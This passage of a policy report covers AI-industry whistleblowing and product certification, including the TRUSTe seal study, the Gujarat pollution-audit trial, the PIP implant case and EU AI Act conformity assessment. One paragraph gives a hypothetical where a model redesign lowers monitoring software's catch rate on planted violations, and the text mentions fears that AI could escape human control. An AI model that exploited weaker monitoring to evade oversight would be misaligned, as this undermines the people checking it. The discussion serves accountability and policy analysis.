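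The same letter, citing The New York Times, says two other employees warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the release schedule. If this account is right, those two are the clearest whistleblowers in the affair, because they reported a specific failure to people who could have corrected it.

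It is less clear whether the three dismissed researchers were whistleblowers. They say they shared nothing confidential with outsiders and were doing their jobs. If so, their conversations with METR and Greenblatt were not whistleblowing, and the dismissals were unfair for another reason. They might have a better legal claim over what they said inside the company, where they reportedly campaigned to keep AI systems open to outside scrutiny. Whether California's law covers that depends on exactly what they reported.

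OpenAI has not published its evidence, and press reports differ on the subject of the suspected leak. The Journal reported that it concerned model designs, while Bloomberg mentioned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nobody has publicly established who The Information's source was, or whether anything the three shared concerned a danger. The disappearing messages prove little, since people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide things, but they also make it harder for the researchers to show that they did nothing wrong.

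The phone checks may deter people whose reports the law does protect. If an employee had used Signal to arrange a meeting with the Attorney General's office, she would have had to show that chat to her employer or explain why she refused.

### Was Jacob Coxon a whistleblower?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, Curi reports. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. Coxon was due to appear at a hearing at her request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

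Whether Coxon is a whistleblower depends on what he disclosed. The race between AI companies is public knowledge, and many outsiders already believe that AI could escape human control. An insider who resigns and says these things gives a public warning, which his experience makes more credible, but he reveals no new fact about the company. Coxon also attacked Anthropic's safety practices. If he described a particular test that the company had skipped, for example, that part of his speech would be whistleblowing, even if the rest was only a warning, because outsiders could not have known about the skipped test and a regulator could investigate it.

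A bill that Menin sponsors would give whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties that AI companies pay after a reported violation. A whistleblower might receive a share for providing a dated record showing that a company had skipped a legally required test, but not for a statement like "gambling with our lives," which does not identify a violation.

A general warning may do more good than a narrow report if it persuades legislators to act. But a worker who hears the press call Coxon a whistleblower may assume that any sincere public warning is protected, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect public statements. Coxon had already resigned, so Anthropic could not dismiss him. The colleagues who endorsed him while keeping their jobs were at greater risk.

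### Contractors, data workers and visa holders

In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who rated and improved the output of Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and working conditions. They worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, or for its subcontractors. Two of the contractors complained to the federal labour board that their dismissals were unfair. Google said those firms were the employers and responsible for working conditions.

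That dispute was about pay more than danger, but the same arrangement would make it harder to report a safety problem. A rater who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not know which version of the model she is rating, or whether anyone has already fixed the problem. She can tell her supervisor at the outsourcing firm, but the supervisor has no control over the model and doesn't want to annoy the AI company. If the company then sends the firm less work, it has not dismissed anyone, and she would struggle to identify an act of retaliation. An American whistleblower law may also not cover a data labeller in Kenya.

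Some well-paid engineers are also in a weak position because of their visas. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold an H-1B, which ties their permission to work to an employer. If they lose the job, they normally have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Whistleblower claims take longer. Even under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker could have to wait 180 days for the Department of Labor before taking her case to court. Visa status has not been central to any prominent AI case, but workers who kept quiet because of it would not have brought cases.

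### Few regulators can judge a technical report

In the week that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, California's Attorney General sent the company an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models. News also broke that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials therefore wanted relevant evidence from employees, and the law might let employees give it to them, but these officials work in offices staffed mainly by lawyers.

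Suppose an employee reports that a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In the company's tests, monitoring software caught 90 of 100 planted violations by the old model and 70 of 100 by the new one. An investigator would have to find out whether both models faced the same tasks, whether the tasks resemble real use, and whether the company has other safeguards that compensate for the drop. She would probably need access to both models and someone who can rerun the tests.

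Even specialists find evaluation hard in the time they get. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research in for six days, and critics said METR had too little time and access. An agency could hire evaluators like these, but few exist, and they depend on AI companies for access to models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

The shortage also makes private safety groups more attractive to worried staff, because a researcher like Greenblatt would probably understand such a result at once, while the official the law recognises might not.

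### What company policies promise and omit

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, a few months after the row over exit agreements. The policy gives staff several internal ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. It also forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith and confirms that staff may go to government agencies.

Anthropic put its promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it manages the risks of more capable models. The October 2024 version covers fewer subjects than OpenAI's policy, since its anonymous channel is for reporting breaches of the scaling policy. But it gives staff more freedom to criticize the company publicly, because Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Earlier that year, the company had admitted that some of its severance agreements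 contained such clauses. Google and Meta have relied mainly on general codes of conduct, which forbid retaliation but contain little about dangerous models.

Companies revise these texts, so a worker needs to read the current one.

As first published, neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's gave staff a clear rule about informal conversations with outside safety researchers, and the October dispute arose over such conversations. Employees need to know which outsiders they may talk to, what they may share with each, and who will answer doubtful cases in writing. The policies also did not say when the company may ask to look through a personal phone. Neither gave figures on how many concerns staff had raised, how long the company took to deal with them, or how many of those who raised them had left within a year. Without such figures, staff must rely on rumours to judge whether the hotline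 is safe.

AI companies have tolerated a lot of open criticism. Curi describes their rules on posting online as largely freewheeling, and reports that OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. But Curi attributes the researchers' influence to the extreme shortage of top researchers.

### Where workers can get help

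A few organisations help workers before they commit to reporting. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts whether a worry is serious, without revealing confidential information. Psst, which Scorah co-founded, lets workers store what they know in an encrypted "digital safe" and can connect people who have noticed the same problem. The National Whistleblower Center helps people find a lawyer and is campaigning for Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

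Bullock's point about private third parties also applies to these groups. A worker who gives one of them a confidential document may have no more protection than if she had sent it to Redwood Research. Conversations with her own lawyer are normally privileged, so it is safer for her to talk to the lawyer first and send documents to nobody else until the lawyer has found a recipient whom the law covers.

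## The argument for certifying AI products

Certification, unlike whistleblowing, does not need an employee to come forward. Whether it makes AI safer depends on how good the examination is, who pays for it and which makers apply. AI certification is too new to settle these questions, so the evidence here comes from checks on websites, factories and breast implants.

### From a standard to a certificate

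Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours on chest X-rays, and a hospital wants to know whether it works.

A committee of doctors, engineers and manufacturers first writes a standard for tumour-detection software. The software must find at least 90% of the tumours in a set of scans that its manufacturer has never seen, and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. The committee also has to decide which patients the scans come from. If they are all adults, meeting the standard does not show how well the software works on children.

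An accreditation body then checks that the would-be certifier can run such a test and has no financial interest in the result, but does not test the software itself.

The company now applies for certification, pays a fee and hands over its product. Cihon and colleagues distinguish the assessor, who examines the product, from the certifier, who issues the certificate, though one body can do both jobs. They recommend that assessors collect their own evidence, since an applicant's documents may be misleading. Here the assessor tests the software on 500 new scans, 200 of which show a tumour. The software finds 184 of the tumours (92%) and wrongly flags 24 of the 300 healthy scans (8%), so it passes.

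The certifier issues a certificate that lists the standard, the software version and its approved use, then retests the software every year and after each major update. If a later version finds only 160 of 200 tumours, the certifier suspends the certificate, and withdraws it if the company doesn't fix the problem.

Certifying a product that does not meet the standard (a false positive) endangers patients. Refusing to certify one that does (a false negative) costs its maker money and may discourage others from applying.

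### Products, processes, organisations and people

A certificate supports conclusions only about whatever the assessor examined. Cihon and colleagues give examples of each type from outside AI:

| Object | Example | A buyer may infer | A buyer may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Underwriters Laboratories' certificates for electrical and fire safety | The product met the standard when tested | It performs well in ways the standard ignores |
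| **Management process** | ISO 9001, for quality management | The maker has procedures for checking and correcting its work | A particular product is good |
| **Organisation** | Britain's Cyber Essentials, for computer security | The organisation had the required safeguards | Everything it sells is secure |
| **Person** | Certified Information Privacy Professional | The holder has shown knowledge of the subject | Her employer follows her advice |

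Cihon and colleagues also rated how closely several types of AI certificate are likely to match the facts. They rated certificates for organisations high, because auditors have long experience of examining companies. They gave low ratings to certificates for individuals, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and to makers' certificates for their own products. They rated independent certification of AI systems "medium" in the paper's text but "high" in its summary table. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has measured the error rates.

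A certificate that is rated highly for accuracy may still not be useful to every buyer. An organisation can have every safeguard its certificate describes and still sell software that misses tumours, so a hospital buying diagnostic software needs a certificate for the product itself. The hospital might also want one for the maker's management process, because it will depend on that process for every update.

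### The market for lemons

The economic case for certification starts with Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explained how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Akerlof's example was used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Buyers who can't tell lemons from good cars will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of the best cars keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of fairly good cars keep theirs too.

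In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so both would gain from trading any car. But at a price *p*, owners offer only cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on sale is *p*/2. The average car on sale is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price. This is true at every price up to 2, so nobody trades. If both sides knew only the average quality, or both knew the quality of each car, cars would trade.

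Akerlof concluded that dishonest sellers harm honest ones as well as the buyers they cheat. He listed remedies including guarantees, brand names and licences, and described diplomas as a way to certify workers' skills. He added that the certifying institution must be credible, because a diploma from an unreliable school does little to help a talented student.

Cihon and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, starting with the claim that makers know far more than buyers. The case for that claim is strong. Some qualities of an AI product show up only over many observations. A certifier with thousands of results can tell whether a hiring tool is biased, while one rejected applicant can't. Other qualities, which Cihon and colleagues call "Potemkin attributes", can't be seen from outside, such as how thoroughly the company tested the product before release. Some buyers can protect themselves better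 than Akerlof's could, however. A large hospital could try the X-ray software on its own past scans or demand a guarantee, though a small clinic probably could not.

The argument also assumes that buyers would pay for better quality if they could see it. This holds for cars, because the person who buys a bad car has to drive it. The assumption is less reliable for AI, because the harm often falls on someone other than the buyer. An employer may lose little when its hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants, and may prefer a cheaper tool to a certified one. Cihon and colleagues accept that voluntary schemes need customer demand, and suggest that governments could increase that demand through tax credits or liability law.

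If buyers do care, makers have a reason to improve their products to earn the certificate. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in which certified companies were more likely to have good management practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. But well-run companies may be more likely to apply in the first place, so certification may explain only part of the difference.

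The standard must also measure something that matters. Cihon and colleagues warn that a rule can go out of date or move a problem elsewhere. A rule that AI systems must use a particular dataset, chosen because it represents different groups well, would prevent makers from switching to a better one later. A demanding performance standard might make systems use more computing power and therefore more energy.

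Above all, the certifier has to be accurate. The whole argument fails if unsound products get certificates about as easily as sound ones.

### How a certificate can mislead

Take a market of 2,000 products, of which 1,400 (70%) are sound. All 600 makers of unsound products apply for a certificate, but only half of the sound ones do. The certifier passes 95% of the sound applicants, or 665 of 700. Everything then depends on how many unsound applicants it passes:

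| | Passes 20% of unsound applicants | Passes 60% of unsound applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Certified: sound / unsound | 665 / 120 | 665 / 360 |
| **Sound share of certified products** | **85%** | **65%** |
| Uncertified: sound / unsound | 735 / 480 | 735 / 240 |
| **Sound share of uncertified products** | **60%** | **75%** |

A buyer benefits from looking for the stricter certifier's certificate but would do better to avoid products with the laxer certifier's, even though the laxer certifier passes nearly all the sound applicants and rejects 40% of the unsound ones.

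Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. A certificate is good news about a product only if

P(certified | sound) > P(certified | unsound).

A certificate is useful to buyers only if sound products are more likely to get one than unsound products. In this market, half of the makers of sound products apply and 95% of those pass, so 47.5% of sound products are certified. Every maker of an unsound product applies, so the certifier must pass fewer than 47.5% of them.

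The weak point is which makers apply for certification. If all the makers of sound products applied, the laxer certifier would pass 1,330 sound products and 360 unsound ones without any change to its testing. Then 79% of certified products would be sound, compared with 23% of the rest.

The example assumes that bad makers want certificates more than good ones do. This is plausible because a company with a strong reputation gains little from a certificate, while an unknown or disreputable one may gain a lot. The example also assumes that makers never improve their products to pass, which may make certification look worse than it is.

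### Website seals

Edelman found a market that behaved like the one with the laxer certifier. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. To test whether these sites were safer, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that ran automated checks on websites. Its systems gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered and checked for spyware.

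By SiteAdvisor's tests, 50 (5.4%) of the 924 popular sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the more than half a million sites without it. In terms of Edelman's rule, an untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. The difference remained after he accounted for the sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

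TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites said about themselves and on user complaints. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change its practices as a result. Edelman cites a source that counted two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe also charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year, so refusing or expelling a site cost it money.

In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before receiving the seal. The failure rate proves little unless we know how many applicants should have failed. The changes are a better defence, because Edelman compared certified sites with other sites and not with their own earlier versions. TRUSTe may therefore have improved bad sites that remained worse than average. Even then, the seal would have misled users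 who took it to mean that a site was safer than others.

SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe also measured different things. TRUSTe's privacy standard did not limit how many emails a site could send, for example, so a site could flood its users with junk mail and still comply. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have deserved their certificates. Edelman is probably right that users read the seal as a general sign of good practice, but when a site meets the standard and still sends junk mail, the fault lies more with the standard than with TRUSTe's checks. Edelman discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

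A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants in more detail, did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) found untrustworthy. But the sample is small, and the advantage was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated association between the seal and trustworthiness was negative. BBBOnLine seems to have avoided TRUSTe's problem, but it is unclear whether its seal was a positive sign.

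In theory, users should learn to ignore a seal like TRUSTe's, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that it survived because some users learn slowly or never learn. The early members were reputable companies, and later members benefited from the trust those companies had built. He estimates that the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from zero in 1998, when it had only a few dozen, to 3.4% in January 2006. He had to assume that sites that were untrustworthy in 2006 had always been untrustworthy, so the trend is suggestive at best.

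### Who chooses and pays the inspector

TRUSTe's fees gave it a reason to be lenient, but Edelman's data can't show that the fees caused the leniency. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their approval every two years, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

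Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had largely failed. They sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors had probably skipped some measurements.

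The researchers then ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work;
- independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings;
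- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the engineers'.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so it is unlikely that the trial just attracted more honest auditors. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

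This is the best evidence that accurate outside checks can change what companies do, and it is much stronger than the correlations for ISO 14001. But the auditors reported to a regulator that could punish the plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. A voluntary AI certificate carries no such penalty, unless losing the certificate means losing customers. Pollution also has a legal limit and an agreed way to measure it, which many AI risks lack. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

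The trial can't show which of the four changes produced the effect, because the treated plants received all four together. The changes also didn't end false reporting. Auditors in the treated group still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% in that range.

### The PIP implants

A certifier can also fail because the maker deceives it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier acting as a notified body. From late 2002 PIP filled implants with an unauthorised, industrial-grade silicone gel. By the time PIP's implants left the market in 2010, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received them, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. The French health ministry advised the women concerned to have the implants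 removed as a precaution.

TÜV defended itself by distinguishing between certifying a product and certifying a process. It maintained that its job was to inspect how PIP made the implants, not to check the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. A patient who heard that her implants were certified would have been unlikely to realise this.

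A process inspection might still have exposed the fraud. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled in February 2021 that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. For example, if each implant holds 300 grams of gel, 10,000 implants need three tonnes, so a company that made that many but bought only one tonne from its authorised supplier must have got the rest elsewhere.

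TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that a notified body could not have detected the fraud, and that German courts dismissed the claims against the company in more than 240 decisions. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but so many dismissals show at least that judges found the question of fault difficult.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a German patient's case on what a notified body must do (CMS, *PIP-case*, 2017). The body has no general duty of surveillance, but once there are signs that a device may break the rules, it must take every step needed to meet its obligations (Wery, *Dispositif médical non conforme*, 2017). This is weak protection against careful fraud, because when a maker hides its gel well, an inspector won't find any signs without comparing purchases with production.

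An AI company could deceive a certifier in much the same way, by submitting one version of a model for testing and selling another. The certifier would have to check that the version on sale matched the one it had tested, because retesting the submitted version would not reveal the switch.

### Random assignment

Gujarat responded by stopping companies from choosing their auditors. According to J-PAL, the regulator introduced software across the state in 2015 that assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can decide who audits whom.

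Ten years later, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment and forbid auditors to have financial ties to the companies they examine. But the rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines and let auditors accept work assigned by the company running the project. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. This matters because Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of their reform to depend on one another. An auditor chosen at random will still do a poor audit if the fee doesn't cover the cost of a good one, and may still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the readings.

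A government could adopt all of these measures for AI products that need a certificate before sale. This is harder where certification is voluntary, because a maker that dislikes having its assessor assigned at random can go to a rival scheme that lets it choose. Large buyers could prevent this by accepting certificates only from schemes that assign assessors.

Compulsory certification would also solve the problem of who applies, since makers of sound products could no longer opt out. Cihon and colleagues report that compulsory schemes achieve higher compliance, although voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. However, compulsion does not make the tests more accurate. PIP's defective implants, for example, had the certificate required for sale in Europe.

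### Repeat checks

A certification scheme needs to recheck both products and certifiers. Retesting products catches those that have changed since they passed. Rechecking a sample of the certifier's results, as the engineers did in Gujarat, catches a certifier that is careless or dishonest. The sample can be fairly small. If a certifier has falsified ten results and inspectors recheck a random 20% of all its results, they have about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of the falsified ones (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

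Some visits for the product checks should be unannounced. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditors were coming, even during the trial, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. The engineers who did the rechecks arrived without warning.

More checking costs more, and the cost can bring back the original problem. Suppose the stricter certifier in the earlier example becomes so slow and expensive that only a fifth of the makers of sound products apply, while all the makers of unsound products still do. It would certify 266 sound products and 120 unsound ones. Then 69% of certified products would be sound, slightly less than in the market as a whole, so the certificate would be worthless despite the rigorous checks.

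Something like this may have happened to BBBOnLine. Its detailed reviews produced a backlog, and it had issued only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Cihon and colleagues therefore advise schemes not to make assessments onerous for applicants. A reasonable compromise is to test every product for the most dangerous failures and only a random sample of products for other failures.

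### Making certifiers liable

Edelman proposed that certifiers should be liable for their worst mistakes if they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it approved a site, and its terms told users not to rely on its certificates. If it had owed money to the people it misled, lenient decisions would also have cost it money. As a milder measure, Edelman suggested requiring certifiers to publish the complaints they receive about certified companies.

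The PIP cases show that liability works slowly in practice. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed this in 2015, and in 2018 France's highest civil court set that reversal aside and sent the case to Paris, as Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In separate proceedings, the Aix court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others whose documents did not show they had the certified model, according to Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW put the award at €3,000 per plaintiff. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the French appeal courts reached very different conclusions in 2021.

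Even judges who blamed TÜV had trouble deciding when its responsibility began. Cour de cassation (2023), a May ruling by France's highest civil court, partly annulled an appeal judgment for contradicting itself. The appeal judges had held that TÜV's failings let PIP use the European mark from April 2001. But they had also found that the fraud began at the end of 2002, and that TÜV should have spotted the inconsistent accounts at an audit in November 2004.

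An AI certifier that faced this much uncertainty might charge high fees to cover the risk, or refuse to certify unfamiliar products. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by defining the certifier's duties in advance, including how often it must make unannounced visits and which records it must compare. A court could then ask whether the certifier had performed those duties, instead of deciding years later what a careful inspector would have noticed.

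## Certification and audit schemes for AI today

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will bar companies from selling many kinds of AI system until someone has checked that the systems meet its requirements. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, the maker will do this check itself. The United States has no comparable general law. Companies there can seek voluntary certification, and lawmakers have focused on audits of the companies that train the most capable models.

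### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

The AI Act's conformity assessments apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

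Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and security. They must also run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. Who checks all this depends on the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments:

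| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, exam scoring and most other uses in Annex III | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker or a notified body if the maker has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

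Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three checks that a maker must make when it assesses its own system. The maker verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the product meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

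Under the Act, the company whose hiring software marks down older applicants must look for bias in its data and document what it did. But nobody outside the company has to run matched applications through the tool before employers start using it. A regulator can inspect the tool later and punish the company for a false declaration, but by then the software may have rejected thousands of people.

The Act's recitals justify this limit as an initial measure while professional certifiers gain experience with AI. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III without new legislation. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has protected people and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

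Biometric systems get more scrutiny under the EU AI Act. Their makers may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements, or common specifications, which the Commission writes as substitutes. A maker that applies only part of a standard must have the system assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated for this work. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

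The tumour-detection software from the earlier example would be assessed under the EU's law on medical devices, which normally requires a notified body to assess software that helps doctors make a diagnosis. That body would check that the software meets the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Some other product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that they may still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, provided the standards or common specifications they follow also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

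The same regulation removed machinery from this system almost entirely. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What a notified body examines

When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it examines the maker's quality management system and the system's technical documentation, and returns later for surveillance, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* describes. It can see the data used for training and testing, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. It can ask for access to the trained model only when other checks have proved insufficient. A certificate lasts at most four years for a use listed in Annex III and five for a product covered by Annex I.

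Assessment by a notified body under the AI Act is certification in the strict sense, and a fairly demanding form of it. The body must assess both the maker's procedures and the particular system, whereas PIP's certifier said it had to inspect only the manufacturing. The notified body may, however, do much of its assessment from documents.

Makers can normally choose any notified body, which creates a conflict of interest. The 2026 amendments remove this choice in a few cases. The AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the maker applies to the Commission, which must delegate the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body does it badly. The maker still pays the notified body directly.

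This arrangement assigns auditors, as the researchers did in the Gujarat trial, but it lacks the trial's central fund for paying them. It will also cover few systems. Only biometric systems in Annex III may need a notified body, and the AI Office does not supervise regulated products that a company builds on its own model unless they are part of a very large platform or search engine.

### What the CE mark will mean

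After a successful assessment, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. The mark already appears on toys, chargers and many other goods sold in Europe. The maker uses it to declare that the product meets every EU law that requires the mark.

On a hiring tool, the mark will mean only that the maker has assessed the tool and vouches for it, though many buyers will probably take it for official approval. ISO/IEC would call this a declaration, not a certificate. A maker that uses the mark falsely breaks the law, so it is more than a marketing label.

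A buyer can sometimes tell from the CE mark whether an outside body assessed a product. According to the European Commission's *Article 48*, the mark should include the identification number of any notified body responsible for the assessment. Software can carry a digital mark in its interface. But a product may fall under several EU laws, and a notified body may have assessed it under only one of them. A buyer who sees a number should still ask for the certificate and check that it covers the AI.

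### When a system changes

A maker must have its system assessed again after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The duty applies even if the maker does not plan to sell the changed system to new customers.

Systems that keep learning after sale would need constant reassessment under this rule, so the Act makes an exception for them. A change to such a system does not count as substantial if the maker described it in the documentation for the first assessment.

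Suppose the hiring tool learns from recruiters' decisions. Its maker documents that scores will shift over time, and that the pass rate for older applicants will stay at or above 80% of the rate for equally qualified younger ones. If the ratio falls from 90% to 84%, the tool is still within the plan and needs no new assessment. If it falls to 70%, the change is outside the plan and the tool may no longer comply, so the maker has to assess it again. An employer that starts using the tool to choose whom to dismiss has changed the tool's purpose, and may take on the maker's duties if the maker never intended that use.

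The exception is sensible, but it relies heavily on the maker's honesty when the maker is also the assessor. The maker writes the plan, decides whether a change falls outside it, and then judges whether the changed tool complies. For a biometric system or a medical device, a notified body would at least review the plan.

A company may also turn another company's general product into a high-risk one, for example by building an exam-scoring system on a chatbot. The company that builds the new system becomes responsible for the assessment. Since the 2026 amendments, the original maker must give it documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The original maker can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and many makers will probably do so.

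### Why the dates moved

In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for products. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. As a result, no company needs a conformity assessment under the Act as of December 2026, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, already require one for some AI products.

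The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union's recitals, this exemption covers every unit of a type and model if the maker sold at least one before that date. A company could sell version 4 of its hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to hundreds of others in 2029 without ever assessing it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

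Makers therefore have a reason to release products just before the deadline and then leave their design unchanged. This may not be worth much for software that needs frequent improvement. Makers of stable products benefit more, but the people those products misjudge are worse off.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and objects that the delay leaves them in place. Her description of the changes as cosmetic is broadly right for hiring or credit tools, whose requirements are almost unchanged. It is less fair to the changes for machinery, or to the Commission's new power to drop requirements that another product law already covers.

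### One harmonised standard so far

The Act's requirements are general. For example, a maker must achieve "appropriate" accuracy, but the text gives no percentage. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a maker that follows them is presumed to comply.

The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard delivered was EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became a harmonised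 standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development at that point.

EN 18286 covers the maker's procedures. Following it gives a company a presumption that its quality management system complies, but not that its product is accurate, secure or trained on suitable data.

Makers of biometric systems may assess themselves only where standards or common specifications cover the requirements for the system itself, and EN 18286 does not. If no further standards or specifications arrive by December 2027, all of these makers will need a notified body. Manufacturers that hoped to avoid outside assessment under a product law would have the same problem from August 2028. Late standards therefore increase demand for notified bodies, which are also arriving late.

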